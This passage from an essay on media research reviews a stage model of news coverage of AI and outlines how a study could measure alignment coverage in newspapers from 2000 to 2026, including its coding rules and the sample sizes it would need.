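Another view is that the early coverage needs no special explanation. In 1991, drawing on news coverage of AIDS, Everett Rogers and colleagues proposed that a new issue passes through four stages: initial, scientific, human and political. Chuan and colleagues applied this to AI. Many stories about science and single events suggested an early stage. But nearly half of the articles discussed effects on society as a whole, and the share that touched on politics rose from 22 per cent in 2016 to 37 per cent in 2018, so they thought the human and political stages were beginning.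 Reporters also cited scientists more from 2009 to 2012 and politicians more from 2015.

The model's sequence is roughly right, but it has no stage for business, which had been the leading topic in most years since 2012. It also predicts that the debate will become political, but not which problem politicians will take up. AI became thoroughly political after 2018, but alignment remained a small part of the coverage for years. To tell whether alignment was simply late, researchers would need to track it separately through the same stages.

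### The missing study

Nobody has counted coverage of alignment as a separate category in the same set of newspapers from 2000 to 2026. Joining the existing counts into one series would confuse changes in press coverage with changes in the researchers' methods.

A better study would keep the same outlets throughout, including tabloids and television transcripts as well as *The New York Times*. It would search for "robot", "algorithm" and "automation" as well as "artificial intelligence", since articles about a wrongly specified goal have used all of these terms, and would not rely on the word "alignment". It would need a plain rule for which articles count as being about alignment, for example that the article describes a system pursuing something its designers or users did not intend. The boat that circled for points would count. COMPAS would go under fairness, and a drone that kills the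 people its owner selected would go under weapons. An article could have several labels, because a story about Tay belongs under both alignment and abuse.

The sample would have to be large. If one AI article in a hundred concerns alignment, a random sample of 399 will contain about four. The number needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95 per cent confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

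If the share is 1 per cent and the margin is 0.2 points, researchers need about 9,500 articles for each period they compare. Five periods would require more than 47,000, so software would have to do most of the labelling. If the software wrongly included just 1 per cent of the articles outside that share, it would roughly double the count. For each period, people would therefore have to read every article the software selected and a random sample of those it did not.

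Each record should also include the exact date, the event that prompted the article and everyone it quoted. Researchers could then see whether alignment stories followed new systems, campaigners' letters or laboratories' own reports. If doubts among AI researchers had held coverage back, coverage should have grown as their survey answers changed. If people were debating values under other names, articles about fairness, privacy and weapons should together make up a large share of the total well before 2018. Linking any of this to public opinion would be harder for the early years, because researchers can't go back and ask readers in 2005 what goals they expected machines to have.
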